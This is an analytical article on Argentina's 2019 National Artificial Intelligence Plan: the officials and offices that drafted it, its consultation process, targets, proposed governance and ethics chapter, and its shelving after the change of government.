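# Who drafted Argentina's 2019 National Artificial Intelligence Plan, and what became of it

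## The officials and offices that drafted the plan

Argentina's National Artificial Intelligence Plan (*Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, often shortened to ArgenIA) is a 242-page policy document. The Government Secretariat of Science, Technology and Productive Innovation prepared it in 2018 and 2019, the last two years of Mauricio Macri's presidency. A planning office inside the secretariat, headed by the engineer Jorge Aguado, did most of the work, and Lara Medialdea was the plan's coordinator. About 400 people from companies, universities, civil society and other government offices contributed at meetings. Macri's government reportedly approved the plan on 9 December 2019, the day before it left office.

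A national AI plan sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and which offices are responsible for carrying it out. Such plans usually cover training, research, data, computing power, the use of AI in business and public services, and ethics. Canada's 2017 plan was the first. According to the Argentine government's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, about twenty countries had plans in operation by 2019, and many more were developing them.

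### The six officials on the authorities page

The authorities page at the front of the plan lists six people in order of rank, beginning with Macri and Alejandro Finocchiaro, the minister of education, culture, science and technology. Finocchiaro was responsible for the plan because the science secretariat had become part of his ministry in 2018. Macri's role was to approve it by presidential decree, which the drafters listed as the sixth of their seven stages. Both men's responsibility was political, and Annex I, an eight-page account of how the plan was made, records no drafting by either of them.

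Lino Barañao, the third official named, was the science secretary, and had been science minister until his ministry was downgraded to a secretariat. His secretariat produced the plan, but he did not draft it himself either. He left that to Aguado, the secretary of planning and policies in science, technology and productive innovation. According to Annex I, Aguado's office, the planning secretariat (SPPCTI), was responsible for the design and general coordination of the whole process.

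Ortiz Recalde (2022) interviewed Aguado for her master's thesis, *Análisis comparativo de Planes Nacionales de Inteligencia Artificial*, which describes his career. An industrial engineer, he held marketing posts at IBM and Dell before entering government in 2011 to run a digital education project. He became undersecretary of policies at the science ministry in 2015 and was promoted to planning secretary in August 2017. In the interview, he highlighted the plan's attempt to connect the public and private sectors and its attention to high-performance computing, which he considered a precondition for developing AI in Argentina.

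Sebastián Guerriere held Aguado's previous job as undersecretary of policies. Annex I lists no task under his name, but his undersecretariat contained the National Directorate of Policies and Planning, whose staff supplied concepts and helped design the working methods and run the meetings. Of the six, only Medialdea held a post that existed for the plan. It is unclear how Medialdea and Aguado divided the work, because the annex describes offices and rarely individuals.

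The drafters also had a scientific adviser, the "Principal Investigator", who advised the planning secretariat during the process and helped validate the final text. Slides dated August 2018, also titled *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2018), already show the Principal Investigator leading the work with the general coordinator and the planning directorate. The same person was to lead a scientific committee once the plan was in force. The authorities page, Annex I and the slides do not name the adviser, although the plan lists its officials down to the coordinator.

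Many people appear to have written the plan's text. The government bodies that ran the meetings helped the science secretariat write a starting document on each theme, turned the participants' contributions into reports, and proposed corrections to the plan. The planning secretariat then combined the material.

### Two demoted ministries and two parent policies

When work began in early 2018, Argentina had a ministry of science and a ministry of modernization, which was in charge of digital government. In September 2018 Macri merged several ministries, and these two became "government secretariats". The science secretariat moved into the education ministry, and the modernization secretariat, under Andrés Ibarra, moved into the office of the chief of cabinet.

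Both had formally lost the same rank, but observers interpreted the changes differently. The *Documento Salvemos la ciencia argentina* (2019), a protest against the condition of public research, described the end of the science ministry as another consequence of budget cuts that had left most of the sector's institutions almost adrift. The OECD, which Argentina was then trying to join, described Modernization's move as a step toward the centre of government, intended to reduce fragmentation. The office that drafted the AI plan was now a level lower, inside a large ministry, while its partner in digital policy was close to the cabinet chief. The OECD's *AI National Plan*, a database entry with a start date of 2019, still lists the science ministry, which Macri had abolished the year before, as the responsible body.

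The plan took its mandate from two broader policies, each belonging to one of these offices. *Argentina Innovadora 2030* was the science secretariat's national strategy for science, technology and innovation, succeeding one that ran to 2020. (The "AI" in the plan's abbreviation, "AI2030", stands for *Argentina Innovadora*.) Under this strategy, the secretariat defined a set of "National Challenges", one of which was the AI plan. These were large problems that public research institutes and universities were to work on together to produce lasting public benefits.

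Modernization was responsible for the Digital Agenda 2030, the national digital strategy. Macri created it by signing Decree 996/2018 on 2 November 2018, and the official gazette published the text as *Agenda Digital Argentina* (Boletín Oficial, 2018). The agenda's five themes were the legal framework, infrastructure, education and digital inclusion, the digital economy, and digital government.

The drafters wrote that both policies included the need for a national AI strategy as part of their vision. That overstates AI's place in the Digital Agenda. The Argentine government's *Bases para la Agenda Digital Argentina*, the annex to the decree, lists AI among new technologies in its introduction and mentions it again in a passage on education, but AI does not appear in its vision statement, its eight objectives, or the decree itself.

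The dates also suggest that the science officials had started on an AI plan and wanted a government-wide framework to put it in. Aguado presented the plan at a regional forum on AI and smart cities in May 2018, five months before the decree. His slides, the Argentine government's *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial*, list placing the policy within the national digital agenda as one of the plan's objectives, though that agenda had no decree behind it yet. Nobody responsible for the Digital Agenda appears to have ordered the plan.

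### What the Modernization secretariat did

The plan describes the science secretariat as the "coordinator of the design". Modernization's documented role was smaller and ran mostly through the Digital Agenda. Under Decree 996/2018, Modernization's secretariat for digital government and technological innovation coordinated the Executive Board (*Mesa Ejecutiva*), the interministerial body that was later meant to carry out the AI plan. The board had seven member offices, including Modernization and the science secretariat, and each had to send someone with at least the rank of national director. Board members attended the first presentation of the AI plan in late 2018 and took part in validating the finished text.

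It is less certain that Modernization ran any of the working tables (*mesas de trabajo*), the meetings of officials and outside experts where the plan was developed. A chart in Annex I shows the bodies that coordinated each theme, and the surrounding text mentions seven government bodies that ran meetings, without naming them. The Executive Board also had seven offices. If these are the same seven, Modernization ran at least one theme, most naturally public-sector use of AI. But the drafters did not equate the two groups, and the matching number is weak evidence that they are the same.

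Another possible trace of Modernization is a sentence that the drafters borrowed. According to the decree's preamble, the former modernization ministry organized interministerial working tables, with officials from various departments, to identify national priorities in digitalization. A sentence in the AI plan is nearly identical, except that the priorities concern AI and no organizer is named. Perhaps the science secretariat held new meetings on AI and somebody reused familiar wording to describe them, or perhaps these were Modernization's earlier meetings, redescribed. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence that the ministries held a separate round of talks on AI.

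### From the first survey to the final text

In early 2018, the planning secretariat began surveying the number of AI professionals in Argentina, along with the country's AI research projects and institutes, companies, public supercomputers and projects already in use. Its staff did this mostly by meeting people from each sector, business chambers and other government offices. At the same time, they compared other countries' AI plans. Aguado's slides from May 2018 cover France, Japan, China, the United States and Finland. By August, the comparison included Canada and South Korea but no longer Finland.

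The structure grew quickly over the same months. In May there were five lines of work: regulation, financing, education, social impact and awareness, and development and adoption. By the August slides there were thirteen "strategic axes", the themes into which the officials divided the drafting:

- talent
- data
- supercomputing infrastructure
- research, development and innovation
- use in the public sector
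- use in the private sector
- convergence between the two sectors
- the impact on work
- financing
- regulation and ethics
- international links
- communication and public awareness
- an AI innovation laboratory

The finished plan has eleven thematic chapters, because the drafters folded financing into research and public-private convergence into data.

Towards the end of 2018 the planning secretariat presented this outline to 85 representatives of the sectors it wanted to involve. They included the members of the Executive Board and people from research centres, universities, companies, unions, business chambers, international organizations, civil society and consultancies. According to Annex I, they broadly agreed with the approach and then recommended professionals and experts for the working tables, so much of the later participation came through this first group.

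The tables proper started in February 2019, with one for each axis. These thirteen meetings set the objectives for each axis and the targets for measuring them. Officials then wrote an initial report on each axis and sent it to the participants and others in the field for validation. Thirteen more tables, starting in May, discussed lines of action for each objective, the organizations that had to be involved, and possible obstacles. Other tables covered subjects where several axes overlapped. Advisers from universities, other organizations and international bodies also gave opinions on particular questions such as the use of data, regulation, the ethics of AI systems and their social consequences.

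The organizers followed the tables with an "unconference", a meeting with little or no fixed programme where attendees propose the topics. They opened it to civil society and to anyone who had not yet taken part. The planning secretariat then combined the contributions into a single plan, and the Principal Investigator and a group of experts from the various sectors, including the Executive Board, validated it. A presidential decree was to follow, then a round of operational planning under the board.

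The participation figures in the plan differ slightly from one passage to another. One passage of Annex I lists 396 participants in 32 working tables over seven months. A few pages later, and again in the body of the plan, the figures are "more than 400" experts from 45 organizations and 82 companies, also in 32 tables, over nine months.

| | One passage of Annex I | Later passage, also in the body of the plan |
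|---|---|---|
| Duration | 7 months | 9 months |
| Participants | 396 | more than 400 |
| Working tables | 32 | 32 |

Some of these differences probably arise because the drafters were counting different things. The seven months fit the period of the tables, February to August 2019, and the nine months may start with the presentation to the 85 representatives in late 2018. Neither figure covers all of the work, which began in early 2018. Two rounds of thirteen tables account for 26 of the 32, and the other six would be the meetings on overlapping themes, though the drafters did not give that breakdown. The higher number of participants could include people who came only to other events, or it could be 396 rounded up. The better number to use is 396, because it is exact and refers specifically to the meetings. Ortiz Recalde also gives it, but as an approximate figure.

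### Whether the public discussed it

However, Ariel Vercelli, a researcher at Argentina's national research council, wrote in *Regulations and artificial intelligences in Argentina* (2024) that the plan "was never publicly discussed or implemented". His footnote on the same page describes the consultation's 32 tables and the range of experts who attended them, so he cannot have meant that nobody outside the government had a say.

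This most likely means that there was no open debate about the finished proposal, for instance in Congress or in a public comment period. The account in Annex I is compatible with that. Nearly all participation was by invitation or recommendation, and officials had set its limits beforehand, since the thirteen axes were in the slides of August 2018, months before the 85 representatives saw the outline. The unconference, the only event open to everybody, took place before the planning secretariat had a complete text, so attendees could comment only on parts of the plan. Validating the whole plan was left to the Principal Investigator, selected experts and the Executive Board.

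An online channel might have let more people contribute. The timetable in the August slides includes a "virtual" stage for drawing up recommendations on each axis, alongside the working tables. Annex I does not list this stage, and it describes the 32 tables as face-to-face meetings. The drafters may have dropped the online stage, or run it on too small a scale to think it worth reporting.

Several hundred people outside the government discussed the plan's contents while officials were writing it, and Aguado was describing the project at a public forum as early as May 2018. Vercelli's statement that the plan was not publicly discussed is therefore wrong if he meant discussion during the drafting. He may have meant that neither citizens nor legislators had a chance to debate the completed plan before the government adopted it, and nothing in the drafters' own account contradicts that.

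## The plan's aims, targets and proposed management

The completed plan's central aim was to make Argentina the regional leader in AI by 2030. The drafters wanted to keep the country from merely consuming foreign technology or adopting AI so late that local development suffered. They did not explain how to judge whether Argentina was leading, and their statement of the aim mentions no ranking, rival country or indicator.

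The National Artificial Intelligence Plan gives two reasons for optimism: AI does not need heavy investment in complex infrastructure, and Argentina has talented people. Other chapters weaken both reasons. In the supercomputing chapter, the drafters wrote that scientists were already requesting more computing time than the national network could offer, and that the plan would add to the demand. In the talent chapter, they started from a shortage of people with AI training.

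Under the central aim came five general objectives:

- increase economic growth by helping industry and public administration to develop and adopt AI, and strengthen the companies that produce it
- promote inclusive and sustainable AI that improves people's quality of life
- reduce the risks to society, jobs, personal data and privacy, and keep automated systems from reinforcing discriminatory stereotypes
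- develop talent and technical capacity, and support basic and applied research in the public and private sectors
- connect government bodies, researchers, professionals and companies across the country

The Argentine government's entry in the OECD's policy database lists six objectives, because it counts regional leadership as one of them. It also gives the plan's end year as 2029, one year earlier than the drafters did.

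### The economic case

The drafters relied on a 2018 study by the Buenos Aires think tank CIPPEC for their account of the economic benefits. *Inteligencia artificial y crecimiento económico* models economic growth at three speeds of AI adoption, using Argentina's experience in earlier industrial revolutions as the benchmark. In the slow case, Argentina adopts AI more slowly than it adopted those earlier technologies, and in the neutral case it adopts AI at the same pace. In the fast case, AI spreads widely and the economy reallocates its labour and capital accordingly. The drafters reported a growth figure only for the fast case, in which GDP growth is "1.4% above the historical trend". They added that the model gave a similar pattern for some individual industries, such as health and manufacturing.

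The figure almost certainly means 1.4 percentage points a year. If the historical trend were 3%, for example, growth would rise to 4.4%, and after ten years the economy would be about 14% larger than on the old trend. A 1.4% increase in the growth rate itself would bring it only to 3.04%, a difference too small to justify a national plan. Just before this passage, the drafters cited an Inter-American Development Bank projection that AI could raise Latin America's growth from 3% to 4%, a gain of similar size.

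Still, their wording allows either reading, and they were not careful with units. They wrote that the consultancy PwC estimated AI could add 15.7 "trillones" of dollars to the world economy by 2030. PwC meant American trillions, and a Spanish *trillón* is a million times larger.

The CIPPEC figure assumes fast adoption of AI, and the plan's drafters did not calculate how much their own measures would contribute to it, so the figure is not an estimate of what the plan would achieve. The drafters included one warning, from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, that AI's effects on the incentive to innovate could offset some of the productivity gains.

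### Thirteen axes, eleven chapters

Nine of the thirteen axes became chapters of their own. The drafters merged the other four into two chapters, putting public-private convergence under data and financing under research.

Both mergers narrowed the axis that lost its own chapter. In the Argentine government's slides from August 2018, convergence was a theme about putting AI into practice, grouped with public-sector use, private-sector use and the impact on work. In the finished plan, convergence is mostly about sharing data. The state holds most of the data on energy, health and education, for example, and the drafters wanted agreements that would let companies use it without endangering privacy.

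Financing shrank to a few measures in the research chapter, such as grants, an annual call for joint projects and a search for foreign funds. This mattered because it left no chapter covering the plan's total cost.

Each chapter was to have a responsible public body, a diagnosis, objectives, targets, indicators and lines of action. The education ministry was responsible for talent, and the science secretariat for supercomputing, research, and ethics and regulation. The Ministry of Production and Labour was responsible for private-sector use and the impact on work. The Modernization secretariat was responsible for data and public-sector use, which gave it a larger part in carrying out the plan than it had clearly had in writing it.

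### The targets

The plan contains dozens of targets. Many have no number, such as creating a network of AI research centres or a programme to help small companies adopt AI. The main numerical ones are these:

| Chapter | Numerical targets | Responsible body | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 110 AI specialists; 1,500 professionals with AI training; 50 experts back from abroad | Education ministry | None |
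| Data | 5 annual conferences; 10 half-yearly training courses | Modernization secretariat | Frequency only |
| Supercomputing | 1 centre with 2 petaflops; AI equipment in 10 institutions; 2 agreements with cloud companies | Science secretariat | None |
| Research | 10 new laboratories; 15 projects in strategic areas | Science secretariat | None |
| Public sector | 4 pilots | Modernization secretariat | 2020 |
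| Public sector | 5 projects in internal management; 5 in services to citizens | Modernization secretariat | 2020–21 |
| Private sector | 20 projects in incubators; 20 in accelerators | Ministry of Production and Labour | None |
| Impact on work | 100 grants a year for science students; 10 retraining projects | Ministry of Production and Labour | Frequency only |

The computing centre was to run at two petaflops, or two thousand million million calculations a second. The drafters specified this speed in single precision, in which the computer stores each number in 32 bits. That is enough for most AI work, though many scientific simulations need the greater accuracy of 64 bits. The centre was to serve researchers, as well as small companies and new projects that could not afford their own machines. It would have joined a national network of 26 centres with 48 large computers, many of which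 were near the end of their useful life of about five years.

The training figures are harder to interpret, because the target lists do not explain how a "specialist" differs from a "professional". The talent chapter suggests that the 110 specialists would work on AI itself, while the 1,500 professionals would come from fields such as engineering or biotechnology and learn to apply it. Both numbers are small for a country that, by the drafters' count, had 2.5 million university students. With 24% of them in science and technology, the target was one trained professional for every 400 science and technology students.

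Bringing back 50 experts was more ambitious. The drafters had found 289 researchers and grant holders at CONICET, the national research council, who had published on AI or provided related services. Fifty more would have increased that group by about a sixth. Some might have taken posts at CONICET or in university laboratories, and others might have joined particular research projects.

The plan's target for new laboratories is ten in the executive summary but eight in the research chapter, with no explanation for the difference. The drafters had counted 14 university laboratories working on AI or its social effects, so ten more would have been an increase of about 70%, and eight a little under 60%.

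Incubators help people turn an idea into a company, and accelerators invest in young companies to help them grow faster. The plan's goal of twenty incubated and twenty accelerated projects was modest, since one existing government seed fund had already supported more than 1,200 ventures of all types through incubators. The AI Innovation Laboratory had its own targets of ten incubated and ten accelerated projects, and it is unclear whether these counted towards the plan's totals.

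Only the public-sector projects have a calendar date. The August 2018 slides divided the plan's execution into two stages, 2020 to 2025 and 2025 to 2030, but the target lists do not assign anything to either stage. None of the targets has a stated cost. The closest thing to a spending target, in the research chapter, was to get government departments to put at least 0.3% of their budgets into research and development of any kind, not just AI. The OECD entry estimates annual spending at "5M-20M" but gives no currency. A dollar cost tens of pesos in 2019, so the amount would be tens of times larger in dollars than in pesos.

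The biggest gap is between the targets and the economic case. Argentina could have met every target in the table and still followed CIPPEC's slow path, because the fast scenario depends on companies across the economy adopting AI, and the plan sets no target for how many should. It lists the number of adopters only as an indicator, with no starting figure or goal. Yet the drafters knew that adoption was a problem, since participants in the working tables had told them that demand from companies was far below its potential, especially among small ones.

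### Who was to manage it

The National AI Plan proposed that the Executive Board, the interministerial body of the Digital Agenda 2030, draw up an action plan for AI every year, with projects, targets and indicators. The board would present it to the Planning and Monitoring Council, made up of the ministers of production and labour, of education and science, and of foreign affairs. The council would then monitor the action plan's progress.

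Each of the seven offices on the board was to choose which of its departments would do the work and appoint one person to coordinate the AI plan internally.

The executive director of the AI Innovation Laboratory would handle day-to-day management. The laboratory was to be a new body where companies, universities and government would work together on AI. The director would have staff to run projects with industry, would coordinate with the departments responsible for everything else, and would report directly to the board.

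The plan proposed two advisory committees. The Principal Investigator's scientific committee of senior researchers would help choose research priorities and give technical advice. A multisector committee of unions, companies, business chambers, civil society and universities would study the effects of AI on different industries and suggest ways for them to cooperate.

The board and the council already existed on paper under the Digital Agenda decree. The role of Principal Investigator also existed, at least during the drafting. The government still had to set up the laboratory, both committees and the proposed ethics bodies.

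This made the earliest deadline difficult to meet. The board was to choose the areas of government for the four pilots in 2020, the laboratory was to manage them, and the scientific committee was to advise on whether they were feasible. So before the first pilot could start as planned, the government had to create two new bodies and appoint a director within the year.

The drafters also divided responsibility loosely. They made the board responsible for "execution" of the annual plan and the laboratory's director responsible for "implementation" of the national one. Presumably the ministries would decide and the director would manage, but the description of the director's post does not include authority over a ministry that did not do its part. No health office sat on the board, although health was among the industries the drafters wanted to prioritize.

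The science secretariat had asked for a specific line in the 2020 national budget bill to pay for putting the plan into operation and for the planning this required. The drafters did not say how much it had requested. In the August 2018 slides, budget approval came after the plan's presentation and before its execution, so officials had understood early on that the plan would need its own funds.

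### Whether it was a policy or a report

In *Regulations and artificial intelligences in Argentina*, Vercelli argues that the document is "more of a report on AI, or an overview" than a plan. He describes it as an initial, descriptive text, full of "could" and "should", with a linear idea of innovation. He also says it had no administrative structure or budget when the government approved it, and was never implemented.

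The description fits much of the text. The diagnoses are long surveys of foreign strategies, Argentine institutions and possible effects of AI, often written in the conditional. Even some of the targets are for more study. The chapter on work, for example, sets targets of studying how AI destroys and creates jobs, developing a model to measure its impact, and inviting scientists to research the same question.

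Elsewhere the drafters mostly used the future tense, but they often promised only that officials "will work with" a university council, a business chamber or a cloud company. Some of the targets depended on bodies outside the national government's control. For example, the drafters wanted AI in the compulsory school curriculum of all 23 provinces, but the provinces write their own curricula.

Vercelli's point about linear innovation is weaker. In a linear view, scientists make discoveries and companies later turn them into products. Some of the research chapter follows that order, but companies would also publish their technical problems on a government platform for researchers to solve, and would help pay for research on problems they had chosen themselves.

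The drafters described a chain of command, made public bodies responsible for the plan's chapters and listed indicators for measuring progress, none of which an overview of AI would need. The public-sector chapter is the most like a policy, with deadlines, a responsible office and concrete steps such as a model contract for buying AI systems. The lack of structure and budget is a better reason to call the plan a report than the fact that it was never implemented, since governments often abandon policies. But that lack has more to do with how the government handled the plan than with what the drafters wrote.

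The document is best described as an unfinished policy. Its drafters called it a set of guidelines and a framework, and left operational decisions to the board's annual plans. That is a reasonable way to plan for a fast-changing technology, but it meant the next government would have to write the documents that set the costs, most of the dates and the order of priorities.

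## What the plan said about ethics and regulation

The plan's chapter on ethics and regulation is fifteen pages long, and the drafters returned to the subject in the chapter on public-sector use. They described AI as an immature technology that could affect people's legal rights and cause harm that would be hard to reverse. They were fairly concrete about the risks, but their proposals were vaguer and mostly amounted to advice that a government office or company could ignore.

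### Bias, privacy and black boxes

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on one part of their data and test it on the rest, so if the data describe the wrong population, the model can pass its test and still make bad decisions about the people it is used on. Argentina's 2019 National Artificial Intelligence Plan contrasted obvious errors with hidden ones. Anyone could see the mistake when camera software reported that Asian people in photographs had closed their eyes, but when software predicts that a borrower will default, the lender has nothing to check the prediction against, and the borrower may just pay a higher interest rate.

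Accurate data can also lead to discrimination, because these models use the past to predict the future. The drafters asked whether a model should reflect society as faithfully as possible or correct for its inequalities. They left the question open in the ethics chapter but came close to answering it in the public-sector chapter, where they wanted developers to remove discriminatory data and compensate for data shaped by historical discrimination.

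On privacy, the plan warned that the profiles companies and governments build of people can last for years, and that automated systems become harder to avoid as more industries adopt them. It said public bodies should tell people when they store their personal data or share it, even with another government office. It also warned that malicious use of AI could restrict people's freedom of expression and their ability to vote freely.

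A "black box" is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it reaches its result. The drafters gave two causes. A large neural network can be too complex for a person to follow, and copyright and trade secrecy can prevent outsiders from examining a program even when an expert could understand it.

The drafters gave the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that it tended to give non-white people higher risk scores. In a 2016 case in Wisconsin, the defence could not see how the model worked because it was a trade secret. The drafters concluded that governments should think carefully before using proprietary software for sensitive decisions.

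The plan said the state should either limit black boxes to specific matters or examine their use strictly, but it did not propose banning them from government. The second option would allow almost any use that had passed a review. On facial recognition, the plan set out the arguments of supporters and critics without taking a side.

### The qualities the drafters wanted, and the OECD principles

The drafters wanted AI systems to be transparent, unbiased, auditable and robust, and to promote social inclusion. These aims resemble the OECD AI Principles, which OECD members and several invited countries, including Argentina, adopted on 22 May 2019. The second round of working tables began around then.

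García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, summarize the five principles. The nearest quality in the plan stands beside each one here:

| OECD principle | Nearest quality in the plan |
|---|---|
| AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth and sustainable development | Promotes social inclusion |
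| Systems should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity | Unbiased |
| People should be able to understand results and challenge them | Transparent |
| Systems should work safely, with continuous assessment of risks | Robust |
| Those who develop and run systems should be responsible for their working properly | Auditable |

The match is weakest in the last row, because an audit can show that a system is faulty without making anyone responsible for the damage. The third row also has a gap. The drafters wanted people to receive explanations but did not propose a procedure for challenging a decision.

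The plan said the OECD's transparency principle "explicitly requires" those who work with AI to provide meaningful information suited to the context. The word "requires" is too strong, since OECD recommendations are not legally binding. Elsewhere in the chapter, the plan more accurately described the principles as guidelines for Argentina to interpret and adapt to its circumstances.

### The proposed bodies and their powers

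The main new institution was to be a National AI Observatory, where officials, researchers, companies and civil society would study the effects of AI. It would monitor other countries' policies, recommend good practices, and help the government develop ethical standards and laws.

It is unclear whether the Observatory would also have audited AI systems. The Argentine government described it as a "consultative and auditing body" when setting out its target for the Observatory, but none of the ten activities listed for it is an audit. The closest is a form that organizations would use to assess their own projects.

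The Observatory was also to prepare algorithmic impact assessments, which review how an automated system might affect people. The drafters took the idea from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. In the institute's version, outside experts can examine the system, and people know when a machine is making decisions about them. The plan's assessments were to cover companies as well as government, with guides to make them easier for small firms.

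The Observatory would work with other public bodies on a scheme for managing a system's risks from design through to use. If a risk was high or hard to reverse, the system could be blocked as a last resort. This was the closest the plan came to giving anyone a veto, but the drafters did not say which office would make the decision or what legal power it would use.

The drafters proposed an ethics committee within the Observatory. Its members would come from different professions and parts of the community, with a balance of age, sex, and ethnic and cultural origin. The drafters modelled it on the committees that review medical research, and it would examine research protocols submitted to it. They called it independent but did not say who would appoint or pay its members, and they did not clearly give it the power to refuse a project. The research chapter mentions both the committee and the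 regulators in connection with project approval, but does not specify which of them would grant it.

The other instruments were weaker:

- **Ethical guidelines.** The drafters proposed a "manifesto" on developing AI ethically and in line with human rights. They attached no penalty for ignoring it.
- **Agreements with two agencies.** One was the Agency for Access to Public Information, which oversees data protection, and the other was the national intellectual property institute. The stated purpose was only to create "mechanisms" that promote ethical AI. Given the drafters' concern about secret code, one useful agreement would have let auditors inspect protected software, but they did not propose this.
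- **Expert opinions.** Courts and other public authorities could ask for advice, for example as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who gives a court an opinion on a case. The drafters thought this would help because few people understood the technology. In disputes, the Observatory's advice would be non-binding.

The plan also called for ethics and law to be included in the training of AI developers, and for courses to teach public officials about the risks. The chapter has no list of indicators, unlike the chapters on work and public-sector use, and its only numerical target is to form links with ten similar bodies abroad.

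### How it would have worked for a public benefit

The plan's two chapters contain enough to work through a case that the plan does not discuss, in which a government agency wants to use machine learning to decide who receives a disability benefit.

The agency would first decide whether to use AI at all, weighing faster decisions against the risk to applicants' constitutional rights. If it went ahead, it would look for a system whose decisions staff could trace and explain. It would be wary of a supplier that refused to let anyone examine the code. It would use a deep neural network only for a narrow task or with a strict review.

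Next, the agency would check the data. The drafters were concerned about Argentina's size and diversity, so a model based mainly on applicants in Buenos Aires would need testing before the agency used it in a remote province. If past officials had treated a group unfairly, developers would have to compensate for that in the data.

The agency would then plan the system with the Observatory, the AI Innovation Laboratory and a new team of government AI experts. This stage would include the impact assessment. The drafters asked the expert team and the ethics committee only to consider whether to put the algorithm in a repository where others could audit it.

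Once the system was running, the agency would tell applicants that it was automated, explain its results and keep monitoring it for errors. A person would take part in the decision "whenever relevant", which leaves the agency a lot of discretion. The drafters were firmer about online content. They wrote that moderating false news and copyright material could not be left to algorithms alone, because machines are poor at interpreting context.

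Very little of this would have been binding. The agency would still have had to obey the constitution, human-rights treaties and the data-protection law. The plan does not require it to wait for an impact assessment or follow the Observatory's recommendations. An applicant wrongly refused would have had to rely on existing appeals, and a judge could have asked the Observatory for an opinion and then disregarded it. The Executive Board's annual plans might have made some steps compulsory.

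The drafters recognized that existing law did not settle the matter either. They asked what safeguards data-protection rules should provide against automated decisions and how those rules should deal with transparency, which are the questions the applicant in this example would most need answered.

The plan's real-world example of successful AI in government was PROMETEA, a predictive system that the Buenos Aires city prosecution service developed in 2017 and that could produce complete legal opinions in minutes. The drafters praised its speed but did not discuss whether anyone had tested it for bias or could explain its results, which shows how far the plan's standards were from practice.

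### Whether the plan treats regulation as a barrier

In *Regulations and artificial intelligences in Argentina*, Vercelli argues that the plan presents the number of public regulations, and people's ignorance of them, as a possible barrier to innovation, and that this "negative sense of public regulations runs throughout the document". He also says the plan fails to distinguish regulating AI from the ethical problems AI may raise.

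The first criticism fits the research chapter, where the drafters complained that scientists had to examine many rules, often did not know them, and lost time trying to interpret them. They proposed a public "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new systems, as a way around "the barriers that regulation places" in front of innovation. A planned National Agency for Emerging Technologies would run it and deal with regulators for the researchers.

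Officials could also use the results from the sandbox to update the law. The drafters claimed that the tests would involve no risk, because permits would be narrow or conditions controlled, but they also said the tests would take place in real-life situations. If a test involved real benefit applicants, for instance, a faulty system could harm them.

The drafters did not take this attitude throughout the document, however. In the ethics chapter, they treated gaps in the law and obsolete rules as dangers. They wrote that competitive pressure to adopt AI quickly could never justify weakening legal protections for fundamental rights. They also criticized existing law, partly because intellectual property rules could stop auditors from examining a system.

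Other chapters fall in between. In the chapter on public-sector use, the drafters wanted rules that would protect rights without "cancelling" innovation, and in the one on work, they wanted to adapt labour law to new business models while protecting decent work. Vercelli is right that they often thought regulation would hinder innovation, but they also thought it was necessary.

His second criticism is stronger. The table of contents lists ethical aspects and regulation as separate parts of the chapter, but the regulation part is little more than a list of twelve items. It puts human-rights treaties and Argentina's data-protection law beside European ethics guidelines and the OECD's recommendations, without separating legal duties from voluntary standards. The Observatory would have worked on both. As the benefit example shows, the list makes it hard to tell which items an agency must follow.

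### How Argentina compared with its neighbours

García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compared the AI strategies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, some of which were still drafts or proposals. They checked whether ethics and human rights appeared in four parts of each strategy: its objectives, its principles, its themes and actions, and its vision and goals. Only Argentina's strategy included human rights in all four parts. It also included ethics in every part except its principles, and Colombia's likewise included ethics in three parts. Counting both subjects, Argentina had seven of the eight possible appearances and Colombia had five.

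This supports the view that the drafters took rights seriously, but it measures how widely they mentioned rights. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez did not score the powers of the proposed institutions, so an advisory committee could count as much as a regulator. Their categories also depended on interpretation. They listed responsibility, transparency and avoiding discrimination among Argentina's principles but did not count Argentina among the countries with ethics as a principle. They also dated the plan to 2020, under Macri, although he had left office in December 2019.

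They singled out Brazil in the comparison for considering reports on how AI affects human rights. They did not mention that Argentina's drafters had proposed algorithmic impact assessments, a similar tool and probably the most practical idea in the ethics chapter.

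## Approval, shelving and treatment by later governments

The drafters expected Macri to approve the finished plan by presidential decree. His government reportedly approved it on 9 December 2019, but Alberto Fernández became president the next day and his officials never carried it out. Javier Milei, who succeeded Fernández in December 2023, has promoted AI much more vocally than Macri or Fernández but has not visibly used the plan.

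### The approval and the missing decree

The approval date comes from Report 125, a set of written answers that Santiago Cafiero, cabinet chief in the Fernández government, which inherited the plan, sent to the Senate in mid-2020. Argentina's cabinet chief regularly answers written questions from Congress. In *Regulations and artificial intelligences in Argentina*, Vercelli cites the report for the date and for the statement that the plan had no administrative structure or budget.

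Cafiero's office had a motive to present the previous government's work as unfinished. But the plan itself supports the report's claims about structure and funding, since its drafters were still asking for a budget line and had left the AI Innovation Laboratory for later. The approval date is also fairly credible, because the new government gained nothing by conceding that Macri's had approved the plan.

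The form of the approval is less certain because there is no known decree. Vercelli searched the official gazette for his survey and gives the number of nearly every resolution, provision and decree he discusses, but he cites only Report 125 for the plan's approval. In February 2024 the library of Argentina's Congress, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2024), listed four national measures on AI, the earliest from 2021. A decree approving the plan would have belonged on that list. Macri may have signed something that never reached the gazette, or a minister may have approved the plan by a lesser act, such as a resolution.

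Whether the plan was enacted by decree affects how easily a new government could drop it. A decree stays in force until somebody repeals it. If the plan was only a document that a departing administration had endorsed, Fernández's officials could let it lapse by doing nothing, which would explain why there is no known repeal.

The request for money in the 2020 budget bill also failed, because Congress never passed the bill. The new government started 2020 on an extension of the 2019 budget.

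### Why the plan stalled

Little is documented about why the plan was abandoned. It had no office or budget of its own, and work on it stopped when the government changed. Vercelli writes that it was "quickly forgotten" after Fernández took office. Ortiz Recalde's thesis also dates the plan's abandonment to the change of government. Neither cites a decision to cancel it or names an official who gave a reason.

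Ortiz Recalde's interviews come closest to one. She spoke to six people, including Aguado and Fernando Peirano, an economist who ran the national research funding agency (Agencia I+D+i) under Fernández. All six thought Argentina needed a national AI plan. Some blamed a lack of political will and a poor understanding of why AI mattered, but she does not say who, so this could have been the view of the plan's chief drafter, a serving official or the outsiders she interviewed. The remarks she attributes to Aguado are about the plan's contents, and there are no known later comments from the other named drafters.

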